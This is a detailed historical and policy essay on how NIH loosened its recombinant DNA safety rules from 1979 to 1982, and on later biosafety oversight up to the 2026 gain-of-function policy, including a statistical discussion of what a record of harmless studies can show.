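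The new rules still limited the NIH director, whose every action under them had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment". Under the 1976 rules, NIH was to lower containment only if it had substantial new information. The director could now decide that a risk was insignificant because experts thought so, without any new experiment. The new procedure also made later changes much easier. Fredrickson was pleased that the Guidelines could now evolve steadily, "even to their eventual elimination when the need passes".

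The evidence behind the changes was uneven:

| Change | Support at the time |
|---|---|
| Lower containment for K-12 | Experiments on K-12, plus expert judgement that untested genes would be no more dangerous than the disease factors already tried |
| Lower containment for viral DNA | Mainly the experts' reasoning at Ascot |
| Exemption for species that exchange DNA in nature | Observations of natural exchange, plus the judgement that doing the same in a laboratory adds little risk |
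| Approval by local committees | Complaints about delay, and confidence that most experiments were low-risk |
| Public notice, open discussion and outside members | Demands from critics, and HEW's wish for public trust |

The case that evidence drove the loosening is strongest for E. coli K-12. Researchers had tried to make it dangerous and failed, and the advisory committee heard from the specialists most likely to spot a mistake. But experts still had to judge how far the results applied to untested genes. NIH relaxed the rules for viral DNA before it got its main experimental result.

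Since 1974, the advisory committee's charter had stressed the need for a programme to assess the risks. NIH published its plan for one in April 1979, three months after the looser rules took effect.

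## 1979 to 1982: most experiments are released from the rules

In March 1979, two months after the looser rules took effect, *Science* published the polyoma experiment that opponents had tried to block in court. It directly tested one of the hazards that had led to the 1974 halt. Over the next three years NIH released most recombinant DNA work from its rules, partly because of this and other risk studies, and partly for reasons that had little to do with testing.

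### A tumour virus inside a bacterium

Polyoma is a mouse virus that can also cause tumours in hamsters. At NIH, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin used it as a worst case. No known tumour virus infected hamsters more readily, and injecting a few molecules of the viral DNA into an animal could cause a tumour, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA proved harmless, bacteria carrying DNA from less infectious viruses would probably be harmless too.

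In a P4 laboratory, the team inserted the viral DNA into plasmids and into a virus that infects only bacteria, then grew both in weakened K-12. They then gave the bacteria to animals. No animal became infected or developed tumours.

The team also tested the joined DNA outside the bacteria, with mixed results. Polyoma's DNA is a closed loop that researchers have to cut open to splice into a carrier, and a single cut copy does not easily form a working virus again. A dimer, two copies joined end to end, is potentially more dangerous because it contains one unbroken copy that an animal cell might release. Dimer inserts were still at least ten million times less infectious than the virus, but some combinations of free plasmid and viral DNA did infect animals.

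In microbiology, a margin of ten million is smaller than it sounds, because a millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria. But researchers already knew that polyoma DNA could infect animals without a plasmid, and the results did not suggest that joining it to one made it more dangerous.

This was a real test, because an infection from the bacteria would have been a strong reason to keep the containment levels. But some people argued that polyoma might be unusual, and that other tumour viruses could behave differently inside a bacterium. At one meeting of NIH's advisory committee, someone suggested testing several more. Nobody had settled in advance how many viruses would be enough, so supporters could always stop at the first, even if critics kept asking for more.

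### Four days in the gut

The polyoma experiment left open the older worry that K-12 might live in people long enough to pass its plasmid to other bacteria. Stuart Levy and his colleagues at Tufts University tested this in mice and human volunteers with χ1776, the weakened strain Curtiss had developed. The strain disappeared from the gut within 24 hours when it carried no plasmid, but survived for four days when it carried one.

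Only the second result is relevant to recombinant DNA work, because the bacteria used in that work carry a plasmid. Testing the strain without one would have made it look safer than it was. Surviving for four days is still far from settling permanently in the gut, and a strain that dies out cannot start an epidemic by itself. But the longer it survives, the more chances it has to pass on its plasmid.

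Levy's group published these results in 1980, but critics were citing early findings from the work by the end of 1979.

### A bacterium that makes insulin

Another fear was that a useful product might turn out to be harmful in the wrong place. Newspapers had suggested that bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could settle in people's intestines and upset their hormones. In April 1980 scientists at a workshop in Pasadena, California, calculated how much insulin such bacteria could make if everything went wrong. They assumed that:

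- the bacteria escaped, and someone swallowed them;
- they settled in the gut and replaced all the normal *E. coli*, which make up about 1 percent of the bacteria there;
- they devoted 30 percent of their protein production to proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin;
- the body absorbed all of it, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the result was 30 micrograms, or 0.6 units, of insulin. A person normally makes 25 to 30 units a day, so the bacteria would add about 2 percent. Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes of less than 10 percent.

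The calculation for interferon, a protein doctors were testing against cancer, was less reassuring. Bacteria might release about 70 micrograms, roughly the maximum daily dose then given to cancer patients, and nobody knew what long-term exposure would do. The insulin result is more convincing because the same method could give a worrying answer.

The method measured only the quantity of the product. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had raised the separate possibility that human proteins made by bacteria might lead to autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. A small amount of a protein can provoke an immune response, so a finding that the bacteria would make little insulin does not rule out autoimmune disease.

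### The dissent of 1979

In September 1979 a divided advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments from the Guidelines. Critics outside the committee objected that NIH was still finishing the plan for its risk-assessment programme, which they thought should produce some results before the exemption was made.

Richard Goldstein, a committee member and microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, made the fullest objection after rereading all the risk studies that NIH had sponsored. In *Letter from Richard Goldstein to Donald S. Fredrickson*, dated 29 December, Goldstein (1979) urged the NIH director to reconsider. He argued that the studies' results did not support an exemption and that several were evidence against one.

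Goldstein's argument about polyoma relied on an article that Rosenberg and Simon had just published in *Nature*. They questioned whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks, and pointed out that free DNA had infected mice. Levy's volunteers had carried the weakened strain for longer than scientists had predicted, as Curtiss himself had pointed out to Fredrickson. Other studies had found bacteria surviving better than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches.

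The strongest part of the letter was about tests that nobody had done. Levy's group had not yet studied whether the weakened bacteria could pass DNA to anaerobes, which live without oxygen and make up most of the gut's bacteria. A test of transfer to other *E. coli* would have covered only about one gut bacterium in a hundred. At a conference in August 1979, experts had also suggested testing survival and transfer with wild *E. coli* instead of weakened strains. If even the hardy wild bacteria failed to pass on their plasmids, it would be safe to assume that K-12 would fail too. The polyoma experiment was persuasive because it used the same worst-case reasoning, but no one had yet applied that reasoning to the route that worried the critics most.

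Goldstein also thought the committee was under so much pressure that it was accepting hearsay as fact. The letter gave the example of a December 1979 proposal to copy pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus and send them from a government laboratory on Plum Island, New York, to a P2 laboratory at a company near San Francisco. Experts told the committee that the last US outbreak had been in 1929. After the vote, Sheldon Krimsky, one of the members who was not a biologist, mentioned that there had been an outbreak close to Plum Island the year before, and that officials had to slaughter all the animals in the area.

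One member's knowledge had stopped a mistake in the earlier case of the nerve toxin, but this time the knowledge came too late to affect the vote. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the committee approved copying the virus's genes because it judged that the benefit to millions of animals outweighed the hazard. That judgement may have been reasonable, but members who did not know about the recent outbreak were badly placed to make it.

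Supporters of the change replied that most of the surprises about survival concerned how long bacteria lasted compared with a prediction, and did not show that the bacteria could harm anyone. They also argued that the infections from free polyoma DNA came from a virus that was already more dangerous by itself. The Office of Technology Assessment later summed up the position by saying that no compelling evidence showed K-12 carrying recombinant DNA to be more hazardous than the organisms the DNA came from.

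Much of the disagreement was about what to compare the bacteria with. A bacterium carrying a tumour virus's DNA looked safe compared with the virus itself, but it posed an extra risk, however small, compared with ordinary K-12. The critics wanted someone to measure that risk before the precautions ended.

Berg sided with the supporters. He said the scientists who called for the 1974 halt had imagined researchers using many kinds of *E. coli*, with plasmids that spread easily. He doubted that they would have raised the alarm in the same way if they had known that nearly everyone would use K-12 with plasmids that do not spread easily. His point about K-12 is fair, but researchers had adopted this safer combination partly because the rules required it.

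Goldstein had less evidence for concluding that the hazards looked no smaller than when NIH wrote the Guidelines. Researchers had since tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease, and the bacteria carrying polyoma had caused no infections. But the objection about transfer to other gut bacteria was sound, and none of the supporters' arguments made up for the missing experiment.

### January 1980: a compromise on K-12

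Fredrickson had stepped back from a full exemption before the letter arrived. In October 1979 he had held a meeting to hear both sides. Susan Gottesman, an NIH biologist who had voted with the minority, spoke against the exemption, mainly because of King's argument about autoimmune disease. Rowe, one of the four polyoma researchers, presented the majority's case. He knew the evidence well, but he was also defending his interpretation of his own experiment.

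The most influential advice at the meeting may have come from Emmett Barkley, an NIH safety expert. He said that P1 already provided all the essential physical protection for work with *E. coli*, and that P2 and P3 added no safety for microbes that infect the gut. People usually catch such microbes by swallowing them, and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth prevents that much better than an inward flow of air. Fredrickson had added that ban to P1 in the 1978 revision. By Fredrickson's account, most of the opposition in the room faded after Barkley spoke.

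Fredrickson decided to keep work with standard K-12 under the Guidelines, but at P1. Scientists would no longer have to register it with NIH, and the local committee would treat experiments somewhat more strictly if the bacteria might make a foreign protein. He also planned to send the head of every institution a black and orange P1 sticker for its laboratory doors, to remind them that enforcement was now their job.

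The revision took effect in January 1980. Until then, an institution had to file a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement with NIH, describing the experiment and certifying that it complied with the rules. The revision removed this requirement for about 80 percent of experiments.

Of the four revisions, this one was the most closely tied to evidence. The polyoma results and the work on K-12 both concerned the organism in question, and Barkley explained why the higher levels could be removed without much loss. NIH also kept some restrictions by refusing the full exemption its committee had recommended.

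### November 1980: the end of central monitoring

Johnson reports that ten months later NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for additional host cells. Most of the evidence came from *E. coli*, so it supported this step much less than it supported the January one. Experts could reasonably argue by analogy from K-12 to another harmless laboratory organism, but that is weaker evidence than testing the other organism directly.

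The November revision also abolished the memorandum for the remaining 15 to 20 percent of experiments, which officials considered potentially the riskiest. NIH no longer registered or reviewed experiments whose containment level the Guidelines already specified. The Office of Technology Assessment put these at about 97 percent of permitted experiments, and about 85 percent could now go ahead at the lowest physical and biological containment levels. Fewer than 15 percent needed a local committee's approval before they began.

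NIH still had to approve experiments that had no assigned containment level, new combinations of host and DNA carrier, and exceptions to the bans. Otherwise it relied on scientists and institutions to report significant accidents, violations or problems interpreting the rules, but the Guidelines did not define "significant".

The memorandums had let NIH see whether scientists were misreading the rules and whether one university's committee was as careful as another's. Without them, two committees could interpret the same sentence in opposite ways for years unnoticed. The Office of Technology Assessment explained the change as consistent with the traditional view that government should not interfere in basic research, a view that does not depend on any finding about bacteria.

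It is harder to say how much the forms had improved safety. By 1981 there were three known violations. NIH accepted that the first two were misunderstandings and was still investigating the third, in which the scientist's own graduate students seem to have been the first to ask questions. This suggests people in the laboratory were more able to notice a violation than officials reading forms. But laboratory workers did not always care about the rules. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures, and wrote that among the younger researchers it seemed almost fashionable not to know what NIH required. Scientists were also competing for jobs and grants, which gave them a reason to skip precautions and keep quiet about it.

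The local committees therefore became the main safeguard. Many of a committee's members might be close colleagues of the scientist whose work they were reviewing, and the outside members might not understand the technical details. The committees also did not have to meet in public.

### Companies follow the rules by choice

In May 1979 NIH's advisory committee voted 9 to 6, with 6 abstentions, for the principle that companies and other institutions without NIH funding should have to follow the Guidelines. Califano, the health secretary, kept the system voluntary, and NIH added this system to the Guidelines as Part VI in January 1980.

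Under Part VI, a company could set up its own biosafety committee and ask NIH to check that the membership met the requirements. It could also register its experiments and ask for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit on cultures. Talbot counted 51 companies that had registered their committees by 1983. NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, among other products.

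Companies worried that rivals could use freedom-of-information law to get their secrets from NIH. Part VI therefore let a company ask a government information officer to review its documents before it submitted them. If the officer thought the law would require their release, the company got them back. This protected trade secrets, but it also let a company withhold information relevant to safety, even if the officer did not consider it secret.

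Members of the advisory committee had several objections to how it reviewed companies' work. It discussed their applications in closed sessions, and some members who opposed secrecy refused to take part, so the committee did not hear their views. The committee began reviewing industrial production in September 1979 but had no expert on fermentation, the process by which companies grow bacteria in large tanks, until January 1981. In March 1980 its members were unsure which safety regulations already applied to these tanks.

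The committee then reduced its own checks. From September 1980, an application for large-scale work had to state the containment level but no longer had to describe the equipment. The company's committee decided whether the factory met that level. Members of the national committee could visit, but only to gather information.

Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, argued in June 1980 that members were giving companies a stamp of approval without any authority to do so. "Voluntary compliance is the worst of all possible worlds," she said. She warned that the public and other agencies might assume someone was supervising the work, when the supervisors could only give advice. NIH's director told the same meeting that the agency must avoid the role of a regulator.

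Other bodies were slow to take on the job. The workplace safety agency estimated that it would need about two years to study the risks to workers. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill to require companies to notify the government about their recombinant DNA work, but, as Johnson notes, Congress did not act on it.

Companies still had some reasons to comply. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably judge them by the Guidelines, and Congress might respond to a scandal by passing the law they wanted to avoid. Drug companies also already took similar precautions to keep their products uncontaminated. Some companies did more than the Guidelines required. At Abbott Laboratories, a physician looked into any sick leave longer than one day among recombinant DNA workers, compared with longer than five days among other staff.

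The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, although few people were checking. It was more concerned about newer companies, which might be more tempted to take shortcuts because they were starting behind their competitors and had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable.

### July 1981: K-12 leaves the Guidelines

In July 1981, NIH exempted experiments with K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines, as the committee's majority had wanted in 1979. Johnson attributes the committee's vote to a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees. Researchers also no longer had to register exempt experiments with those local committees.

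People on the local committees knew the work at first hand, so their view deserves some weight, but they also did nearly all the paperwork. The request probably reflected both familiarity and pressure, in addition to the evidence NIH already had about K-12. By then the insulin calculation was available, and scientists had two more years of experience without a known accident. But the case for exempting K-12 was stronger than the case for exempting other hosts along with it.

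### The proposal to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 the advisory committee discussed a proposal to loosen the rules further. It came from David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell, a biologist at Stanford. They wanted to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice, with no penalties for ignoring it. Their plan would also have lowered physical containment for most of the remaining experiments, while keeping the prohibitions.

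Berg strongly supported them. Six years of evidence and experience had convinced him that people had more to fear from government intrusion into research than from recombinant DNA. He pointed out that scientists worked with tumour viruses and other potentially dangerous material under official advice, without comparable rules. It was odd that a laboratory could handle a known disease organism with fewer formalities than K-12 with a frog gene in it. The Office of Technology Assessment confirmed that no federal agency regulated the possession or use of most dangerous microbes.

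The comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. The same office described an international survey of laboratories that worked with arboviruses (viruses carried by insects and ticks). The survey found wide variation in how the laboratories handled different agents. The experts who ran it mostly recommended precautions like those already in the recombinant DNA rules, including suitable containment levels and a biosafety committee at each institution. Britain licensed and could punish laboratories that worked with dangerous microbes.

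The advisory committee asked a working group chaired by Gottesman to study the proposal. The group met in June and July 1981 and did not agree that the rules should be voluntary, but it suggested dropping the detailed membership requirements for local committees. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the full committee rewrote. The committee's version kept the voluntary code and replaced the bans with warnings against copying toxin genes or giving organisms drug resistance they did not already have.

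On 4 December 1981, NIH published the committee's version, which would make the rules voluntary. Three days later, at Gottesman's request, it published her alternative, which would keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and require advance approval from NIH or a local committee for certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for her version over the one it had drafted five months earlier.

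No discovery about bacteria explains the reversal. The two plans differed mainly in whether anyone could enforce the rules and whether anyone would look at the riskiest experiments before they began. Even Berg, who supported the voluntary version, warned that if NIH emphasised the word "voluntary", many scientists would take it as an invitation to ignore the recommendations completely.

The new Guidelines appeared on 21 April 1982. According to Talbot's summary, they exempted more experiments, lowered containment requirements and required fewer approvals than the 1978 version. They also removed the outright prohibitions, so scientists could propose some experiments that NIH had once banned, subject to review. NIH could still withhold money from an institution that broke the rules, and the advisory committee remained. Berg had wanted to keep the committee to watch for new dangers and respond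 if one appeared.

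## After 1982: whether the loosening was justified, and where rules came back

By 1982 scientists could do most recombinant DNA experiments at the lowest containment level and without prior approval. The officials and scientists who had pressed for this thought the evidence justified it. Some who later studied the decisions disagreed.

### Knowledge or interests

Fredrickson and Berg thought that the early fears had been exaggerated and that the rules had followed the science. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* likewise reports that NIH relaxed containment in 1978 because experience had shown many of the feared risks to be "greatly overestimated or simply nonexistent". On this view, the controversy did more damage than the research did. Fredrickson described "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" and thought that scientists had endangered their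 own freedom by restricting themselves.

Susan Wright of the University of Michigan came to a different conclusion. *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994), her history of the controls in the US and Britain, draws on archives, government records and interviews with scientists, executives, politicians and trade unionists. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016), an essay on the same events, she argued that "the exertion of social interests" settled the matter and that the technical problems remained unresolved. Those interests included governments, large companies, new genetic engineering firms and the scientists themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on NIH's advisory committee, took a similarly critical view in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

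The critics argue that the scientific consensus rested on a narrow question. The infection experts at Falmouth mainly considered whether K-12 could become an epidemic organism, and they had good reasons to think it could not. People then cited their answer as if it covered recombinant DNA in general, including other hosts and the transfer of plasmids to wild gut bacteria. The good news also reached the public before the details did. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the workshop's proceedings, wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", but the proceedings didn't come out until the following year.

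This criticism holds up well, because nobody had tested transfer to most gut bacteria when the advisory committee first voted to exempt K-12. Wright's larger claim, that competition and the threat of legislation drove events, is harder to establish.

Britain provides a partial test of whether scientific evidence alone explains the loosening. In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) to advise on experiments. Unlike the American committees, GMAG included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who were particularly concerned about workplace hazards. Although scientists in both countries could read the same studies, British policy differed from American policy until 1978, when worries about foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations and the two policies became similar again.

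The early difference suggests that a committee's membership affects the rules it favours. The later convergence could be a result of competition, as Wright argues, but the new risk studies also reached both countries at about that time, and two countries that read the same evidence sensibly would also converge.

Wright's account also fits poorly with the tests whose results could have counted against loosening the rules. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA had infected mice, NIH would probably not have moved K-12 work to P1 ten months after the results appeared, whatever companies wanted. Interests better explain the steps that had little evidence behind them, such as ending central monitoring.

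### What 250 harmless studies can show

The draft statement written in the name of the 1974 signers cited more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. A short calculation shows how much risk such a record can rule out.

If each study independently has a chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of *n* harmless studies in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest risk still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper limit on the risk per study is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

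| Harmless studies in a row | Risk per study that the record excludes |
|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2 percent, or about 1 in 83 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million |

An activity that harmed someone once in every 100 studies would be alarming, and 250 clean studies cannot quite exclude it.

A longer record lowers the limit, but researchers keep doing studies. If they do another *n* after *n* without an accident, the expected number of accidents could still be as high as three. This matters most when a field is growing quickly, as recombinant DNA research was, because the next 250 studies take much less time than the last 250.

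The record provides almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If each study had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic that killed a million people, each would cause ten deaths on average, which no one would accept. Yet there would be a 99.75 percent chance that 250 studies caused no epidemic, so scientists in 1977 would almost certainly have seen the same clean record whether or not the danger existed.

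Counting Talbot's millions of bacterial clones instead of studies would lower the limit to a few in a million per clone. But most of those clones shared the same host, similar plasmids and similar precautions, so they are not independent trials of everything that might go wrong. They would not have revealed a hazard specific to another host.

Evidence about how an accident would have to happen can rule out much smaller risks than a record of harmless studies can. Suppose that harm requires three steps in sequence, and that researchers try each step 3,000 times under realistic conditions and never see it happen. Each step then has a chance below about 1 in 1,000, and all three together have a chance below about 1 in a billion. That takes 9,000 trials, while a record of harmless studies would need three billion studies to support the same figure. This slightly overstates the advantage, because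 three 95 percent limits are less certain together than one alone. Researchers can also run many trials at once with bacteria, because a single culture contains billions of cells.

This is why the failed attempts to make K-12 harmful and the polyoma experiment are stronger evidence than the 250 studies. They tested particular steps under conditions that favoured an accident.

The weak point of such reasoning is the list of steps, which may be incomplete. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that experts have overlooked another route to harm, an estimate of 1 in a billion for the known route provides little reassurance. Critics had already named another route for K-12, through other gut bacteria, and researchers had tested that route least.

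### What the later record adds

Researchers have now worked with recombinant DNA for about half a century, and nobody has traced a disease outbreak to E. coli K-12 carrying it. This record is more useful than the one scientists cited in the 1970s. It is longer, and it tests the claim that the early precautions were unnecessary, because much of the work after 1982 took place without them.

Recombinant organisms also escaped outright. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that on 4 June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, poured five gallons of recombinant *E. coli* down a sink. If the culture was dense, it held roughly 20 trillion bacteria. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous, but the company's president still sampled water from nearby sewers. Cambridge had kept its own strict rules, and Biogen was then asking for permission to grow cultures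 100 times larger than the city allowed.

Even after fifty years, a slow or scattered harm would probably have gone unnoticed. If bacterial proteins had slightly raised the rate of autoimmune disease, as Jonathan King feared they might, doctors would have had no reason to connect their patients' illness to a laboratory.

Fredrickson and Berg were very probably right about K-12, but Wright and Krimsky were right that the evidence did not justify that much confidence when NIH began to act. The later record could not have informed the decisions of 1978 to 1982.

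### Restrictions that lasted longer

NIH relaxed some rules more slowly than others. In 1976 it banned copying the genes for highly potent toxins, and scientists still need approval from both NIH and their local committee before they do so. The current rule covers toxins for which less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals that receive it.

Drug resistance gets even closer scrutiny. A scientist who wants to give a microbe resistance that it does not acquire naturally needs the NIH director's approval if the change could make a disease harder to control. Antibiotic resistance was one of the concerns behind the 1974 halt. Understanding how a resistance gene works is no reason to worry less, because the gene may well work the same way in a new microbe.

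The rules on releasing organisms outdoors loosened later and against more resistance. The 1978 revision kept the ban but let the NIH director grant exceptions. Stanford researchers asked in 1980 to test modified maize, and a group at Cornell then asked to test tomatoes and tobacco. NIH approved both tests, though neither took place.

In September 1982 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the advisory committee for permission to spray plants with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene that helps ice form. They hoped the "ice-minus" bacteria would protect crops from frost. The committee requested a revised proposal and approved it seven months after the original application. Opponents then sued, and in 1984 a federal court blocked the test because the committee had not adequately considered the test's environmental effects. The National Academies record that an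 appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 1985.

The court could make NIH wait for an assessment, which critics of the K-12 exemption could not do. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for releases among agencies that enforce statutes, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. A National Academy of Sciences paper concluded in 1987 that modified organisms posed no unique hazards in the environment and that regulators should judge them by their properties, not by how scientists had made them. A year later the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, was more cautious. It considered ecological disruption improbable but potentially extremely severe, and recommended ending some exemptions because the science behind them was incomplete. By then agencies had allowed more than 50 releases, mostly small tests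 of organisms they considered low-risk.

In gene therapy, doctors who wanted to put recombinant DNA into patients had to submit their plans to NIH, and its advisory committee could review them in public. In August 2018 NIH proposed to end both the committee's review and the reporting requirement. The change took effect on 26 April 2019, when NIH (2019) published the final notice. NIH gave the purpose as streamlining oversight and returning the focus of the Guidelines to biosafety.

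The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviewed the same gene therapy trials as NIH and had legal power to stop them. Ending NIH's review therefore removed a public discussion and a second opinion, but left a regulator in place. Local committees also kept their role in approving the trials. By contrast, no comparable regulator remained when NIH stopped monitoring E. coli K-12 experiments in 1980.

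### The NIH Guidelines today

The NIH Guidelines are still in force and now cover synthetic as well as recombinant DNA. The current version dates from April 2024 (NIH, 2024). NIH plans to replace them with a policy on research with all biohazards. It published a draft in August 2026, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. Institutions would have six months to prepare after NIH publishes the final version.

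The draft would tighten some rules and loosen others. The present Guidelines cover experiments based on the technique used, so a laboratory can need approval for a harmless modified bacterium but not for a natural one that causes disease. The draft would also cover natural disease organisms and toxins, but would no longer cover modified plants. This would partly address Berg's old complaint that scientists could handle a known disease organism with fewer formalities than K-12.

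In a comparison of the two sets of rules, NIH (2026) also listed several ways in which oversight would move closer to the laboratory:

- One member of a local committee could approve certain low-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee.
- Local committees could lower containment for moderately hazardous organisms without asking NIH, which they cannot do now.
- Institutions would handle minor accidents themselves, though they would have to post every incident report on a public website.
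- Local committees would have to approve only the gene therapy trials that carry particular risks, such as those using products that can replicate or spread from the patient.

In 1980, NIH gave up the central records that let it compare institutions. Making incident reports public would partly fill that gap. People outside an institution now have to request the reports under freedom-of-information law.

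### Controls return for dangerous pathogens

While K-12 became routine, other scientists began making dangerous microbes more dangerous, usually to learn how the microbes might evolve or how to defend against them. People often call this gain-of-function research. The reassuring evidence about K-12 does not apply to this research, because some of the experiments start with a virulent organism and help it spread.

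The controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. In January 2012, prompted by this result rather than by an accident, influenza researchers voluntarily halted such work, much as Berg and the other signers had asked biologists to do in 1974. They resumed a year later. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released new policies for work on certain pathogens in February 2013.

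Accidents prompted the next restriction. In 2014 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed, and someone found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Neither incident involved an enhanced virus, but both showed that people make basic mistakes even in well-equipped government laboratories.

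The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules for deciding whether to fund such research. Klotz and Koblentz traced these rules to the H5N1 experiment and the six years of debate that followed it. They thought the principles were reasonable but the review process could be stronger.

The rules next tightened in May 2024, when the White House expanded the range of studies that needed special review. Covid-19 and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China, prompted the change, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Scientists still disagree about whether the Covid-19 virus came from animals or a laboratory.

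Universities spent a year preparing for the new rules, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. It also called for ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and for suspending such research in the US. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for this research and withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes. The order responded to fears about laboratory escapes that the pandemic had intensified.

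The replacement arrived more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), although their danger is still theoretical.

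NIH had removed its last outright prohibitions in 1982, so the new policy brings back a kind of rule that scientists had persuaded the agency to drop. It also brings back central checks. An independent body must review projects that might produce a banned outcome. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare will not produce one. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

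Scientists have criticised both the ban and its wording. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

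The 2025 pause suggests that safety rules can overreach. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

These projects remain paused until agencies set out how they will apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days, which ran out on 17 November. No report of NIH's own guidance had appeared by early December.

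Like the 1976 rules, the new rules bind only recipients of federal money. The White House acknowledged in July that it would need a new statute to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at every US institution. A separate new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders also binds only federal grantees, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Extending it to everyone else would take an act of Congress.

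## 1978 to 2008: research on why people relax precautions

Because evidence, familiarity and pressure all played a part in the history of recombinant DNA, that single case can't show how strong each of them usually is. From the late 1970s, researchers in several fields used surveys, accident records, experiments and pollution data to study why people relax precautions in other settings.

All of these studies face the objection that people who relax a precaution may have learned that it was unnecessary. To show drift, meaning gradual relaxation that no finding supports, researchers need some evidence that the hazard had not shrunk to match. The strength of that evidence varies a lot between studies.

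### Familiar hazards

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the method. Some participants scored the risks, giving the least risky item a 10 and an item that seemed twice as risky a 20. Others scored the benefits the same way. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier the activity should be. Finally, they rated each hazard on nine scales, such as how new it was and how much people dreaded it.

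Fischhoff's group found that people would accept somewhat more risk from a more beneficial activity. For the same benefit, they would accept more risk if the hazard was familiar and voluntary.

But this survey compared different hazards at one time, so it couldn't show whether people become more tolerant of the same hazard as it ages. Fox-Glassman and Weber came closer by repeating it in August 2013 with 75 people recruited online:

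| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that an activity should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Judgements that its risk was acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Average rating from 1 (new) to 7 (old) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Average rating from 1 (common) to 7 (dreaded) | 2.85 | 2.84 |

This looks like an effect of familiarity, but some of the hazards had also become smaller. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 34 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 2011, and by 2011 the rate of firearm deaths was about a third below its 1975 peak. People who worry less because a hazard has shrunk are learning from a real change in risk. The League's members were also unusually concerned about the environment, so they may already have been stricter than most people.

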